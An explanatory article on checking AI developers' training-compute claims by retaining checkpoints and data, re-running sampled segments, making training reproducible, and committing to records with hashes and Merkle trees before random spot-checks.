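# Keeping weight checkpoints and training data so that claims about AI training compute can be checked later

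## Compute claims and the files a training run leaves behind

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions, multiplications or similar operations on numbers with a decimal point. Training the largest models takes roughly 10^26 FLOP. Governments use the figure to decide which models fall under their strictest rules, and researchers use it to work out why models keep improving. Usually only the developer knows a model's training compute, so several groups of researchers have proposed that developers keep certain files from each training run, chiefly periodic copies of the model and the data it learned from. A verifier, such as a regulator, an auditor or another state, could then repeat parts of the run and check whether the results match the recorded ones.

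### One step of training

A neural network uses a fixed procedure to combine an input with a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and produce an output. Training changes the weights. For a language model, the training data is text split into tokens, each a word or part of one, and the model is trained to predict the next token. The developer feeds in the data in batches and updates all the weights once per batch. Each update is called a step.

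A model with two weights can show how gradients are calculated. Its output is the first weight times the first input, plus the second weight times the second input. The weights are 0.5 and −0.2, and the batch has two examples, one with inputs 1 and 2 and correct answer 1, and the other with inputs 3 and 1 and correct answer 2. The model outputs 0.1 and 1.3, so its errors are −0.9 and −0.7. For each weight, multiplying each error by that weight's input and averaging over the batch gives the gradient, which is −1.5 for the first weight and −1.25 for the second. A negative gradient means that raising the weight would shrink the error.

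Because the gradient from a single batch is noisy, most developers use an update rule that also keeps a running average of earlier gradients. Suppose those averages were −1.0 and 0.5 before this step. Mixing nine parts of the old average with one part of the new gradient gives −1.05 and 0.325. The rule then subtracts a tenth of each new average from its weight, giving new weights of 0.605 and −0.2325.

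Anyone who wants to repeat the step also needs the running averages, which are the optimizer state. With the same weights and batch but the averages reset to zero, the new weights would be 0.515 and −0.1875, and the second weight would have moved in the opposite direction from the original step.

This step took 26 arithmetic operations. Training a large language model involves the same kind of calculation with billions of weights and many tokens in every batch, over thousands of steps or more, which brings the totals to 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

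*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which sets out a method for auditing the fine-tuning of proprietary models, defines a checkpoint as a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer state together. Developers already save checkpoints so that they can restart long runs when chips fail. A restarted run can closely match an uninterrupted one. In *Checkmate* (2025), engineers trained an image-recognition model for 500 steps, then trained it again with the same settings and random seed while halting at every second step and restoring the saved state. The two curves of training error overlapped completely. The engineers were restarting their own job on their own machines, so an outsider with different hardware should expect a less exact match.

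To repeat the training, the verifier needs the checkpoints, the batches in their original order, the settings and the random seeds. Together, these make up the training record. A segment is the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints.

### Who states compute figures, and who can check them

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, which places extra duties on its provider. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, according to the trade news site PPC Land's account of the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The notification includes the provider's own estimate of the compute and the method used to produce it. In the United States, California's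 SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, an article by the Chinese outlet 机器之心 (2026).

In December 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a public claim of this sort. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, mainly discussed whether AI companies should use a measure of text prediction to slow their own progress. According to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026), the article also stated that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train. Outside estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish made the same point on social media and, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家,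 2026), conceded that publishing the information hurt Anthropic competitively. Companies normally keep it secret for that reason.

The statement says "most", which allows exceptions, and "released", which leaves out three internal models that 机器之心 counts on Anthropic's charts. The newest of these scores higher than any Claude model on the market. The statement gives no figure for any individual model. It seems to cover reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model practises tasks for rewards; backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites a clarification from McCandlish to that effect. It is unclear what kind of FLOP Anthropic counted. Chips can multiply 8-bit numbers several times faster than 16-bit ones, so the same total can require quite different amounts of hardware.

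An outsider could hardly confirm even the loose version. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026) notes that most public compute figures are indirect estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which can be off by a factor of 30 or more. With that margin, an estimate of 10^26 could mean anything from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27, a range that includes both the European and the American thresholds. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) points out that half of the models have no estimate, and these are mostly the leading ones. None of the leading models has a figure from its developer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose, ranks training data and training compute among the most opaque topics.

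A reply to backslashN's post shows how such estimates are made. Vladimir Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, roughly the work of 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. After Kaplan's article, Nesov cut the hardware to about 25,000 chips by changing the assumed number format, share of the chips' capacity in real use, and number of training tokens per weight (from 120 to 60). Each change is reasonable, but Nesov adjusted the estimate to fit Anthropic's statement, so it can't count as independent support for that statement.

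Anthropic has made such a correction before, which readers also had to take on trust. In March 2025, Willison (2025) relayed the company's message that Sonnet 3.7, then a recent Claude model, was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

There is no strong reason to think that Anthropic is understating its compute to escape regulation. Since June 2026 the company has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, and McCandlish expects the change to burden Anthropic more than most of its competitors. A low figure would, however, make its research team look efficient. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any single run. If so, laws that start at 10^26 will miss some of the most capable models. backslashN called the news "really bad" for proposed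 international agreements that depend on monitoring compute; Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Either way, governments would be changing thresholds based on a number they can't check.

### Why a verifier cannot simply train the model again

Retraining a large model from the developer's data and code to count the operations is too expensive a way to check a compute claim. An H100 that sustains 5 × 10^14 operations a second, about half its peak speed, would need more than 6,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, and a cluster of 25,000 H100s would need about three months. Few regulators will ever have a spare cluster of that size, and checking every model this way would double the cost of training it. The verifier would also hold the developer's complete data, code and weights, which developers guard most closely.

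*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes partial verification, since repeating all the computation will often be infeasible for the verifier. The developer saves checkpoints during training, and the verifier later picks some of the transitions between them to check. For each one, the developer provides the earlier checkpoint and the data that came next, and the verifier trains from there to see whether the result matches the later checkpoint. Checking more transitions takes more computation but gives a stronger guarantee.

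Suppose the developer of the 10^26 FLOP model divided its run into 1,000 equal segments. Re-running five of them would take 0.5% of the original compute, or about eleven hours on the same cluster. If the result of a re-run closely matches the saved checkpoint, that is evidence that the recorded data and settings produced it from the previous checkpoint, and the verifier can then work out how many operations the segment required. The verifier has to accept a small discrepancy, called the tolerance, because different machines round numbers slightly differently. The developer also has to commit to its files before it learns which segments the verifier will pick. It can do so by publishing a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about the content but no longer matches if anyone alters the file.

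### Claiming too much and claiming too little

The best-known version of the idea is Proof-of-Learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021. It is meant to catch people who copy someone else's finished model and claim to have trained it, and people who take on a share of a large training job but return bogus updates. Re-running suits both cases because a cheat has to produce a series of checkpoints, each of which can be checked by re-running training from the one before. The hope is that forging such a series takes at least as much compute as honest training.

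A legal threshold can instead give developers a reason to understate their compute. A developer might spend 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on a model, report 0.9 × 10^25 to stay under the EU's 10^25 threshold, and submit records for only the reported portion. If those records are genuine, every segment that the verifier re-runs will match, and no sample of them will reveal the omitted work.

A sample of the work done in a training run can support a developer's claim to have done that much work. A claim to have done no more than that is harder to check, even with perfectly exact re-runs, because it implies that nothing else happened. Kaplan's statement is of this second kind, as is any assurance that a model falls below a threshold. For such claims, retained checkpoints and data can show that the developer did at least a certain amount of work, but to establish an upper limit, the verifier needs some reason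 to believe that the record is complete.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for a government or a rival state to check whether anyone has broken a rule on large training runs. It assumes that a developer will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant. The developer would keep a "training transcript" of every run, containing the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints, much as in Proof-of-Learning. The proposal adds logging on the chips, whose built-in software would occasionally save a copy of whatever part of a model's weights each chip holds. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to match each logged snapshot to a transcript that could have produced it. A snapshot that fits no transcript points to a run that the developer left out.

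Inspectors can't check chips they don't know about, so Shavit also proposes monitoring the supply chain to stop developers from secretly buying hardware and under-reporting their total. Shavit acknowledges that this is a high-level design with unsolved problems. Manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and the system can't detect runs small enough to fit on the unmonitored stock. Anthropic's figures make this limit more worrying than it was in 2023, because the smaller a frontier run becomes, the easier it is to fit onto unmonitored chips.

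Much of the engineering since then has still focused on catching people who claim more computation than they did. *Verde* (2025) covers a client who has more than one outside trainer run the same job. If their results disagree, a referee finds the first checkpoint at which they differ, and the trainers repeat the segment leading up to it with more frequent checkpoints. This process continues until the disagreement is narrowed to a single step. With 100 checkpoints at each level, the repeated work stays below 1.1% of the run. *SciCheck* (2026) applies the spot-check to scientific work. One scientist submits a training run and another re-runs randomly chosen segments, because statistics on the submitted results cannot show that anyone carried out the computation.

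In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute, including how much goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that third-party auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that a company can get around almost any limit on AI development by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. Lifland has medium confidence in the proposal.

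## Re-running a stretch of training between two checkpoints

Each step of training depends only on the current weights, the optimizer state, the settings and the next batch. How the model reached that point makes no difference, so a verifier can pick up a run at any saved checkpoint and repeat what came next. Let Wᵢ stand for the weights after step i, and suppose the developer saved a checkpoint every k steps. To check the segment that starts at step i, the verifier goes through four stages:

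1. Load Wᵢ and the optimizer state that belongs to it.
2. Feed in the next k batches from the record, in their original order, with the recorded settings for each step.
3. Take the weights that come out, W′ᵢ₊ₖ.
4. Measure the distance between W′ᵢ₊ₖ and the recorded Wᵢ₊ₖ, and accept the segment if the distance is below the tolerance.

The distance is usually Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. In the two-weight example above, the developer's step ended at 0.605 and −0.2325. If the verifier's machine gives 0.6051 and −0.2324, the distance is about 0.00014, and the segment passes with a tolerance of 0.001. Without the saved optimizer state, the re-run would end about 0.1 away, and an accurate record would fail the check.

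The verifier starts every re-run from recorded weights, so small differences in one segment don't carry over into the next. It can check segments in any order, regardless of how it chooses them or where it re-runs them.

### How Proof-of-Learning sets the tolerance

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) built a full protocol around this comparison in *Proof-of-Learning*. The developer records the weights every k steps, the list of examples in each batch, a hash of those examples, and the settings for each step. It encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it. If the training data is private, the developer can withhold it until the verifier asks about a particular segment. The verifier can then use the hashes to check that the developer has provided the right examples.

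The verifier also has to check where the run began. For a model trained from scratch, a statistical test compares the starting weights of each layer with the random distribution the developer claims to have used. If the run started from an existing model, the developer has to supply that model's training record too, and so on back to a random start. To check a compute claim, the verifier needs this chain as well as the re-runs, because a cumulative total includes the computation used to train the starting model.

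Jia and colleagues set the tolerance by measuring two distances. The re-run error is the gap between an honest record and an honest re-run of it. The reference distance is the gap between two models trained with the same architecture and data but with different random starting weights and data order. The tolerance has to be larger than the biggest re-run error and well below the reference distance, so there is plenty of room to set it when the re-run error divided by the reference distance is near 0. When that ratio is near 1, an honest re-run ends up about as far from the record as an independently trained model would, and no tolerance can separate the two.

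They tested this on two image-recognition networks, ResNet-20 and the larger ResNet-50, training each for 78,000 steps. The table gives the largest re-run error as a share of the reference distance.

| What the verifier repeats | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| The whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| The whole run, in deterministic mode | 0.569 | 0.816 |

A second complete run with the same starting weights, batches and settings ended almost as far from the first as an independently trained model would. PyTorch, a widely used training library, has a deterministic mode that restricts the program to operations that should give the same answer each time. This mode reduced the reproduction error for the smaller network but not for the larger one. It also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

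Jia and colleagues explain the growth with a simple model in which each step adds a little independent noise. In this model, the uncertainty about the final weights, measured as entropy, rises in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of possible paths rises exponentially. A verifier therefore has to keep its re-runs short. In these experiments, re-running 390 steps, one pass through the data, gave a much smaller error than a full re-run. Many developers already save checkpoints that often.

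The right tolerance for a large language model is hard to determine. According to the protocol's description, it depends on the chips, the architecture, the data, the length of the segment and the learning settings, so the verifier has to work it out again for each kind of run. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) notes that other researchers have since passed the original distance check with records that did not come from honest training. A smaller tolerance would leave less room for such records, but the verifier can reduce it only if honest runs differ less from one another.

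### Why two honest runs differ

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 0.4 to 100, the result rounds back to 100, and the same happens with the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Both orders are valid. Every matrix multiplication in a neural network contains long sums like this, and a graphics chip splits them across thousands of parallel threads, then combines the partial sums.

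The order in which numbers are combined depends on the chip. Srivastava and colleagues point out that chip models have different numbers of computing units, so software divides the same multiplication among them differently. Memory also affects the order, because how long a thread waits for its data depends on where the data is stored and how large the chip's caches are. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes of different results that are unrelated to order. Some machines round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Apple's graphics chips treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Even with the same random seed, an ordinary processor, an Nvidia chip and an Apple chip produce different random numbers.

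Much of the variation between runs is less random than it looks. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran trained language models on Nvidia chips without any special settings. When the chip model, software versions, number format and division of work among chips stayed the same, the results were identical to the last bit, even on separate cards rented from two cloud companies. Changing the batch size often changed the results, and a major update to the mathematical library shifted some internal values by 1 to 5%. The only cause of true randomness Cankaya found was "atomic" additions, in which many threads add their results to the same place in memory in whatever order they finish. These were rare in the software Cankaya tested.

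Those tests covered the use of finished models, and training is harder to reproduce. Training computes gradients by working backwards through the network, and the usual code for the attention layers, which let a language model relate each token to the earlier ones, uses atomic additions in that backward pass. A large run also spreads its work over thousands of chips. Each chip computes a gradient from its share of the batch, and the chips then add their gradients together over a network, in an order that can also vary. Any difference carries into the next step, because slightly different weights produce slightly different gradients.

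### Fixing the order of every sum

The most direct remedy is to make the computation repeat exactly, so the tolerance can be zero. The verifier then compares two hashes, and the check fails if even one bit differs.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) measured how much this slows training, using a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and eight H100 chips. They selected a repeatable version of each important operation because PyTorch's deterministic mode is a blanket setting. A training step took 1.6% longer with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% longer with 4,096 and 8.2% longer with 8,192. Almost all the extra time came from the backward pass of attention. Matrix multiplication added about 0.8%, and communication between the chips added practically nothing because Nvidia's switch already summed the gradients in a fixed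 order. On the three-month run of 10^26 FLOP described earlier, these percentages would add between one and a half and eight days.

*DASH* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, gives a less favourable figure. It reports that the repeatable mode of FlashAttention-3, a newer version of the standard attention code, lowers throughput by up to 37.9%. Its own schedule for the ordered additions speeds up the repeatable backward pass by a factor of up to 1.28. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues used the older FlashAttention-2 and timed complete training steps, so the two sets of figures don't necessarily conflict, but they suggest that the overhead depends heavily on the code a developer already uses.

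Making training repeatable reduces performance much more for some ways of dividing a model across chips. In the Llama test, the chips split the weights for storage and exchanged them as needed. Frontier runs often add tensor parallelism, in which several chips each compute part of the same matrix multiplication and must add their partial results at every layer. On eight chips joined by Nvidia's switch, the fast route for this addition stopped giving repeatable results for messages above 128 MB. Of the two configurations that did give repeatable results, one lost 64% of the bandwidth and the other lost 89%, which made it unusable.

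Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say in one place that the 64% loss could add 6 to 10% to the time per step. Elsewhere they expect little effect, because chips can communicate while they calculate, and sending a 100 MB message at the reduced speed takes only about 0.6 milliseconds. That message is below the 128 MB limit, so the example is weak evidence about the larger messages that cause the trouble. They suggest writing a special routine with a fixed order for a group of eight chips, but have not built it. Other ways of dividing the work, such as giving each group of chips its own layers, caused no comparable difficulty.

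Repeatability of this kind holds only for the same chips and software. A verifier with a different cluster needs a stronger property that Donaghy and colleagues call reproducibility, which means getting the same bits on any supported hardware. They work at Gensyn, a company that builds networks of outside computing providers and also produced *Verde*. *Verde* introduced RepOps, a software library that performs every sum in the same order on every machine. Training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on a single A100 chip took about 60% longer with RepOps.

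Donaghy and colleagues then used RepOps to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. They extended the fixed order to the gradients exchanged between chips, and made the sequence of training data independent of the number of chips. Machines differ in how they handle very small numbers, so all of them round these numbers to zero, as the least capable machine does. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash of the model's state at every step. They had to restart the run several times because of engineering problems, and used the hashes to confirm that the repeated steps matched the earlier ones.

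An auditor can repeat a step of Open-1B on one machine, including one with an Apple chip or an ordinary processor. The program does the work of the 48 original chips one after another and adds up their gradients in the order the cluster used. Based on the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report, one H100 would need roughly 15 minutes for a step from the main part of the run and about a day for 100 steps.

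This slowed the run considerably. On six machines with eight chips each, optimised PyTorch code would have processed tokens 5.2 times as fast. On one machine it would have been 6.8 times as fast, or 12.2 times when both versions used the same 16-bit number format. To recover some speed, Donaghy and colleagues trained mostly in 8-bit integers, and the model's training error ended up higher than that of a 16-bit version trained in the same way. They also had to train on a tenth as many tokens as were used for a comparable model, which outperforms Open-1B on most tests. *Verde*'s 60% figure came from a single chip and a less optimised baseline, so the fivefold figure is the better guide to how much speed a developer would lose.

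Open-1B took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, some 20,000 times less than a frontier run of 10^26 FLOP. A fivefold slowdown would stretch a three-month frontier run to more than a year, which no competing developer is likely to accept. The slowdown should shrink somewhat, because creating the hashes took about 6 seconds of each step, and Donaghy and colleagues think that moving this work onto the GPUs would nearly eliminate that time.

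It may be cheaper to let the developer train on its usual hardware and have the verifier emulate that hardware in software. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicts every bit of a language model's internal values as four types of Nvidia chip would compute them. It models how each chip rounds inside its circuits and the order in which the mathematical library adds numbers. So far it handles only running a finished model with 4 billion parameters. Extending it to training would also require emulating the backward pass and the communication between chips, and the training code would still have to avoid atomic additions.

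### Recording how numbers were rounded

Srivastava and colleagues found a way for two different chips to produce matching results without requiring them to add numbers in the same order. The developer trains with more digits than the final model needs and rounds after each layer's calculation. Differences between chips first appear in the last digits, so rounding usually removes them.

The exceptions come from values close to a rounding boundary. Suppose a result must be rounded to a whole number, and the developer's chip gives 2.4999 while the verifier's gives 2.5001. Rounding turns this tiny difference into a difference of 1. To prevent this, the developer logs its rounding directions. Here it records "down", and the verifier's program follows the log and also gets 2.

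The developer can't log a rounding direction for every value, because copying the direction would sometimes create a mismatch. If the developer's chip gives 2.0001 and the verifier's gives 1.9999, both round to 2 on their own, but a verifier told to round down would get 1. The developer therefore logs a direction only when its value is well away from the nearest permitted number, and otherwise logs "ignore". Srivastava and colleagues set the threshold for this distance separately for each type of layer, based on the largest difference they saw between chips.

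The method removed all differences in results between three types of Nvidia chip, both in training ResNet-50 from scratch and in adapting GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, to new text. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the verifier. The verifier needed the log for at most about 25 values per step, a tiny fraction of those recorded. The developer keeps the rest because it can't yet predict which values will matter.

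The compressed log for GPT-2 took up about 20 MB per step. Srivastava and colleagues say that Proof-of-Learning would need more than 140 times as much space, but they assume that it saves all the weights after every step, and Jia and colleagues had found that far fewer checkpoints were enough. The log also grows with the number of tokens in each batch, while a set of weights stays the same size. The GPT-2 test used batches of 512 tokens, and with the 4.7 million tokens per batch that Open-1B used for most of its run, the same model would produce more than 150 GB of log at each step. This makes the method poorly suited to frontier training. Srivastava and colleagues leave extending it to runs on many chips to future work.

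A developer who knows which chip the verifier will use could try to influence the outcome by choosing convenient rounding directions. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a minor risk, because the choice can shift only the few values near a rounding boundary and the developer still has to use the declared data and settings. It hardly matters for a compute claim, because the rounding direction doesn't change the number of operations.

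### Finding the step where two records part

Once an honest re-run gives identical results, any mismatch means somebody is wrong. It could be the verifier, who may have made a mistake or have a political reason to accuse a rival. A third party such as a court can't repeat months of training, so it needs a way to narrow the dispute.

Srivastava and colleagues use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the checkpoints in pairs, repeatedly, until one hash remains. The verifier repeats the training, builds its own tree and compares the final hash with the developer's. If they differ, the verifier compares the two hashes one level down, follows the earlier branch that disagrees, and continues until it reaches the first checkpoint that doesn't match. This binary search takes ten rounds for 1,024 checkpoints. The judge then has to repeat only the training between the last matching checkpoint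 and the first mismatch.

This scheme requires the verifier to repeat the whole run, so it can't be a routine check on a frontier model. But the search works just as well within a single segment. If a re-run of 100 steps ended with different weights, both sides could hash the weights after every step, then use seven rounds of binary search to find the first step where their hashes differ.

*Verde* uses rounds of increasingly frequent checkpoints instead of binary search because there are usually fewer than 100 hashes to compare at a time, and sending them all at once is quicker than going back and forth. Hashing after every step of the original run would be slow, since each hash takes about 15 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters on an ordinary processor.

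After finding the disputed step, *Verde* narrows the dispute to a single operation. A step is a long sequence of operations, such as matrix multiplications, and each trainer hashes the inputs and outputs of every one. The referee looks for the first operation where the trainers' inputs agree but their outputs differ, and repeats only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, so a small agency could settle a dispute about a model that it could never train. The method requires honest machines to produce bit-for-bit identical results, which *Verde* achieves with RepOps.

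### Fitting the tolerance to honest drift

If exact agreement is impractical, a verifier can accept that different chips give different results and measure how much they differ. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this for companies that pay an outside provider to adapt an existing model. Before the job starts, the customer or an independent service honestly trains for a few segments and repeats them on several types of chip. The experiments used ten types, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD.

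Su and colleagues compare gradients, while Proof-of-Learning compares weights. After a re-run, the verifier computes two gradients on one more batch, one with its own final weights and one with the recorded weights. If the two sets of weights are nearly the same, the gradients should be too. They prefer gradients because training rules often limit or scale down each update, which can hide a deviation when only the weights are compared.

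The verifier sorts the differences between gradient values by size and checks the 1st percentile, the 2nd, the 5th and so on up to the largest. A single distance could miss a large change to a few of a million values, because such a change may barely affect the total. Each percentile must stay below its own limit, which is three times the worst value seen in honest re-runs. The verifier applies the same test to the relative differences, so that a small absolute error in a tiny gradient still counts.

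Su and colleagues initially set the limits from the first 100 steps of several models and re-ran the next 3,000. At most 0.433% of the honest steps failed. They then widened the limits threefold and applied those from one training job to a job with different data, layers, input lengths or chips. In the worst case, a limit set on mathematical text rejected 1.1% of honest segments from a set of general instructions. At that rate, an honest developer whose verifier re-runs five segments has about a 5% chance of failing at least once, so a regulator would be unwise to treat one failed segment as proof of a false statement.

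Su and colleagues detected every departure from the declared training that they tested. In these tests, the provider skipped one of the ten parts of each batch, reused an old gradient, calculated with fewer digits than it had promised or altered the input. The resulting differences were on average hundreds to millions of times above the limit. Skipping a tenth of a batch amounts to claiming about 11% more compute than the provider used. The tests didn't cover the reverse, in which a developer processes more data in a step than it records. Leaving a similar amount of data out of the record should change the gradient by a similar amount, so a re-run ought to expose it. A re-run wouldn't detect work done outside the recorded steps.

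The gradient test's advantage over weight distances grew with segment length. Su and colleagues simulated a provider that tried to change selected predictions while staying within each method's limits. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, a tolerance based on weight distance stopped every attempt in segments of one step and none in segments of 2,000. The gradient test stopped every attempt at both lengths. A test that still works over 2,000 steps saves a lot of storage because longer segments require fewer checkpoints.

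With segments of that length, and five committee members who each re-run 5% of them, the total computation was 14.3% more than for training alone. This estimate assumes a run of a million steps that updates 25 million of the model's weights with a simple rule that needs no optimizer state. Most frontier training updates all the weights and needs optimizer state. *OVIG* includes a separate check on the optimizer state but doesn't consider attacks aimed at it.

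The approach also depends on honest calibration. A customer who sets the limits before hiring a provider has good reason to set them carefully. In a compute audit, the developer under inspection is the one who knows the model, code and data, and it would benefit from reporting a lot of drift. The verifier would therefore have to do the calibration itself, using the developer's files and the types of chip that both sides use. Su and colleagues warn that limits may stop working after a substantial change to the model, training method or hardware, and nearly every new generation of frontier models brings such a change.

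### When the record must be the only one that fits

Proof-of-Learning aims only to make forging a proof of training take as much compute as honest training. That is a reasonable standard against someone who steals a model, because a thief gains nothing from a forgery that takes that much compute.

Shavit considers an adversary that breaks the rules and may be a government. To guard against this adversary, repeating the training from a transcript must, with high probability, produce the weights that the chips logged, and no other valid transcript may lead to the same weights. Shavit calls the problem of meeting these two conditions Proof-of-Training-Transcript.

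The second condition is harder to meet, and Proof-of-Learning doesn't require it. Suppose a developer trained a model on forbidden data, or for longer than a treaty allows, and then found a permitted history that ends in the same weights. Every segment of the false transcript would pass, because the computation in it would be real. The forgery would take about as much computation as a second training run, so a standard based only on the amount of computation would not rule it out. A state hiding a training run might accept the extra computation. The protection therefore has to hold against someone with more computing power than the original run needed.

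The tolerance affects how far a verifier can meet the second condition. If the verifier accepts every re-run that lands within a certain distance of the recorded checkpoint, many slightly different training histories can fit the same record. Requiring exact reproduction rules out these near matches, though it can't prove that no other history fits the record.

Being able to repeat training exactly would also make Shavit's chip snapshots easier to use. A chip probably logs its snapshot between two of the developer's checkpoints, and the inspector may receive only a hash of it. A re-run that differs from the original by one bit gives a completely different hash, so allowing a tolerance for small differences doesn't help. Unless the developer can repeat its training exactly, it has to save the weights every time a chip takes a snapshot.

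## Fixing the record in advance and choosing what to check

A re-run is good evidence only if the developer couldn't specially prepare the segment being re-run. Suppose a record has 1,000 segments and the developer knows the verifier will check numbers 12, 340 and 871. It could train honestly for those three and invent the rest, and every re-run would match. The developer therefore has to fix the whole record before anyone chooses segments, and must be unable to predict the choice.

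### Hashes and Merkle trees

A published hash, usually 32 bytes long, commits the developer to a file because nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. The developer can keep a checkpoint secret for a year, but it can't later hand over a different one.

A Merkle tree covers many files with a single hash. Take a run with four checkpoints, A, B, C and D:

1. The developer hashes each checkpoint, which gives a, b, c and d.
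2. It joins a and b and hashes the pair to get ab, then does the same with c and d to get cd.
3. It joins ab and cd, hashes them, and publishes the result, called the root.

If the verifier asks for checkpoint C, the developer sends C together with d and ab. The verifier hashes C to get c, combines it with d to get cd, combines that with ab, and compares the result with the published root. Any change to C would change every hash above it. The verifier never sees A, B or D. With 1,024 checkpoints, ten extra hashes (320 bytes) are enough to check one checkpoint of several terabytes against the root.

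The tree has to cover more than weights. The tree in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* also contains the number of steps taken before each checkpoint, the indices of the examples used since the last one, and hashes of those examples. The developer signs the root. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes separate commitments to the weights, the data and the optimizer state at every step. Using ordinary hashes for everything would make this record too long and too slow to produce, so each part gets its own type of fingerprint. The data fingerprint lets a verifier check any fragment of the text. The optimizer fingerprint only has to show that the state at the end of one step is the state at the start of the next.

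That link between neighbouring segments matters for compute claims because, without it, a developer could drop 400 segments from the middle of a run. *SciCheck* points out that someone could also commit to genuine segments from one run and submit the model from another. Without doing any training, the verifier can check that the hash at the end of each segment equals the hash at the start of the next, and that the last hash belongs to the released model. A developer that leaves out part of the run then has to cover the gap with a false segment, which a re-run can expose.

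Jia and colleagues decided against Merkle trees because an honest re-run ends at slightly different weights, which have a completely different hash. But the verifier can hash the developer's two checkpoints, rather than its own result, to confirm that they are the committed ones. It can then apply the usual tolerance to the distance between its re-run and the second checkpoint. *SciCheck* works this way, so a developer can use hash commitments even if its training isn't exactly repeatable.

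A verifier who suspects that a batch of training text contains a certain book could hash the book and look for a match. The developer can prevent a match by adding a secret random number to each file before hashing it.

### Commit first, draw afterwards

The developer must publish the root before a random draw picks the segments, and must open the files for those segments only after the draw. Shavit suggests opening them inside a closed computer cluster that both sides trust, so that the verifier never takes the raw data away.

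The random number can't come from the developer, or from anything the developer controls. Computing it from the root isn't safe, even though nobody can predict a hash, because the developer could change one irrelevant byte, see which segments the new root selects, and repeat until the draw misses all the false ones. If a forged record has a 5% chance of passing, this takes about 20 attempts, each needing almost no compute.

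In the protocol from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the verifier picks a secret seed and publishes a commitment to it before training starts. The developer publishes its own commitments during the run, and the verifier signs the last one, which fixes the record. The verifier then reveals the seed, and a fixed formula turns it into a list of positions to check. This prevents the developer from predicting the list and the verifier from adjusting it after seeing the record. The second guarantee may matter as much as the first in a dispute between states. *SciCheck* proposes a simpler source of randomness, the hash of the next block on a public ledger, which doesn't exist until after the developer has committed.

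Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also say that if the developer can't produce a file that the draw selected, the verifier must count this as a failure and never draw a replacement. Otherwise, a developer could "lose" every false segment that came up.

### What the developer can fix before training starts

Commitments made during a run fix the record before the draw. Commitments made before the run also make forgery harder, because the developer doesn't yet know what weights the training will produce. Shavit argues that a forger normally works backwards from a finished model to a history that would explain it, and nobody can commit to such a history before the model exists.

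Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that, before the first training step, the developer hash together a full description of the training procedure, the Merkle root of the dataset and the Merkle root of the initial weights. The verifier then picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the developer has to prove that it ran one complete training step on them from the committed weights. The developer can't have prepared this step in advance. The protocol of Su and colleagues also fixes the random seeds, the data order and the learning rate schedule, so that anyone can work out which batch belongs to which step. In that protocol, the customer publishes all this before hiring a provider. A compute audit has no such customer, so the developer would have to make the commitments itself.

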